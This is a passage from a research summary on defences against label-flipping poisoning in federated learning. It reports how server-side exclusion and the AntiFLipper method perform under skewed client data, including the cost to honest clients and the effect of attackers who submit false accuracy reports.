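With stronger skew, the server rejected almost a quarter of honest updates. Accuracy was about a percentage point lower than with weighting alone, which accepted all the attackers' updates but gave them little influence. When a client may be the main source of some digit, reducing its weight seems safer than rejecting its updates. Shrestha and Joshi didn't record which honest clients the server rejected, so they can't say whether those clients held the rare digits. They also didn't test a targeted attack.

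### Client reports under strong skew

Defences that rely on clients' accuracy reports can also mistake honest clients with many difficult images for attackers. Rahman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with no attackers. When the server used the raw reports, it excluded an average of 16.0 of the 20 honest clients at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 18.3 at 0.1, where accuracy fell to 16.3%.

The exclusions came one after another over many rounds, probably because each lost client leaves fewer images of the difficult classes. The model then gets worse at those classes, and the next client that holds them reports a lower accuracy.

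With AntiFLipper's correction for class mix, the server excluded no honest clients at 0.1. Accuracy was 54.3%, still below the 57.6% of plain averaging, because AntiFLipper also changes the clients' weights. With 40% of clients swapping labels and reporting honestly, it found 23 of 24 attackers over three runs and excluded no honest clients. In the two runs where it excluded every attacker, it took about 70 rounds to do so, compared with 15 under moderate skew. The attack success rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.7% for plain averaging.

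AntiFLipper fails under strong skew when attackers report results for their original labels. It finds only 1 of the 24 attackers, and accuracy is 43.1%, about the same as with plain averaging. Under moderate skew, it finds every attacker who lies this way, mainly by checking the direction of changes to the last layer. Under strong skew, honest clients' changes already differ so much that this check catches almost no attackers.

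The correction makes the problem worse. Even false reports carry some evidence of an attack, because the attackers have damaged the model on the classes they hold. A randomly chosen attacker's raw report was lower than a randomly chosen honest client's 64% to 73% of the time. After the correction, the figure was 46% to 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If one client holds every image labelled "truck", the server's estimate of accuracy on trucks is that client's own report, so the client matches the expected accuracy for trucks exactly, whether it is honest or not.
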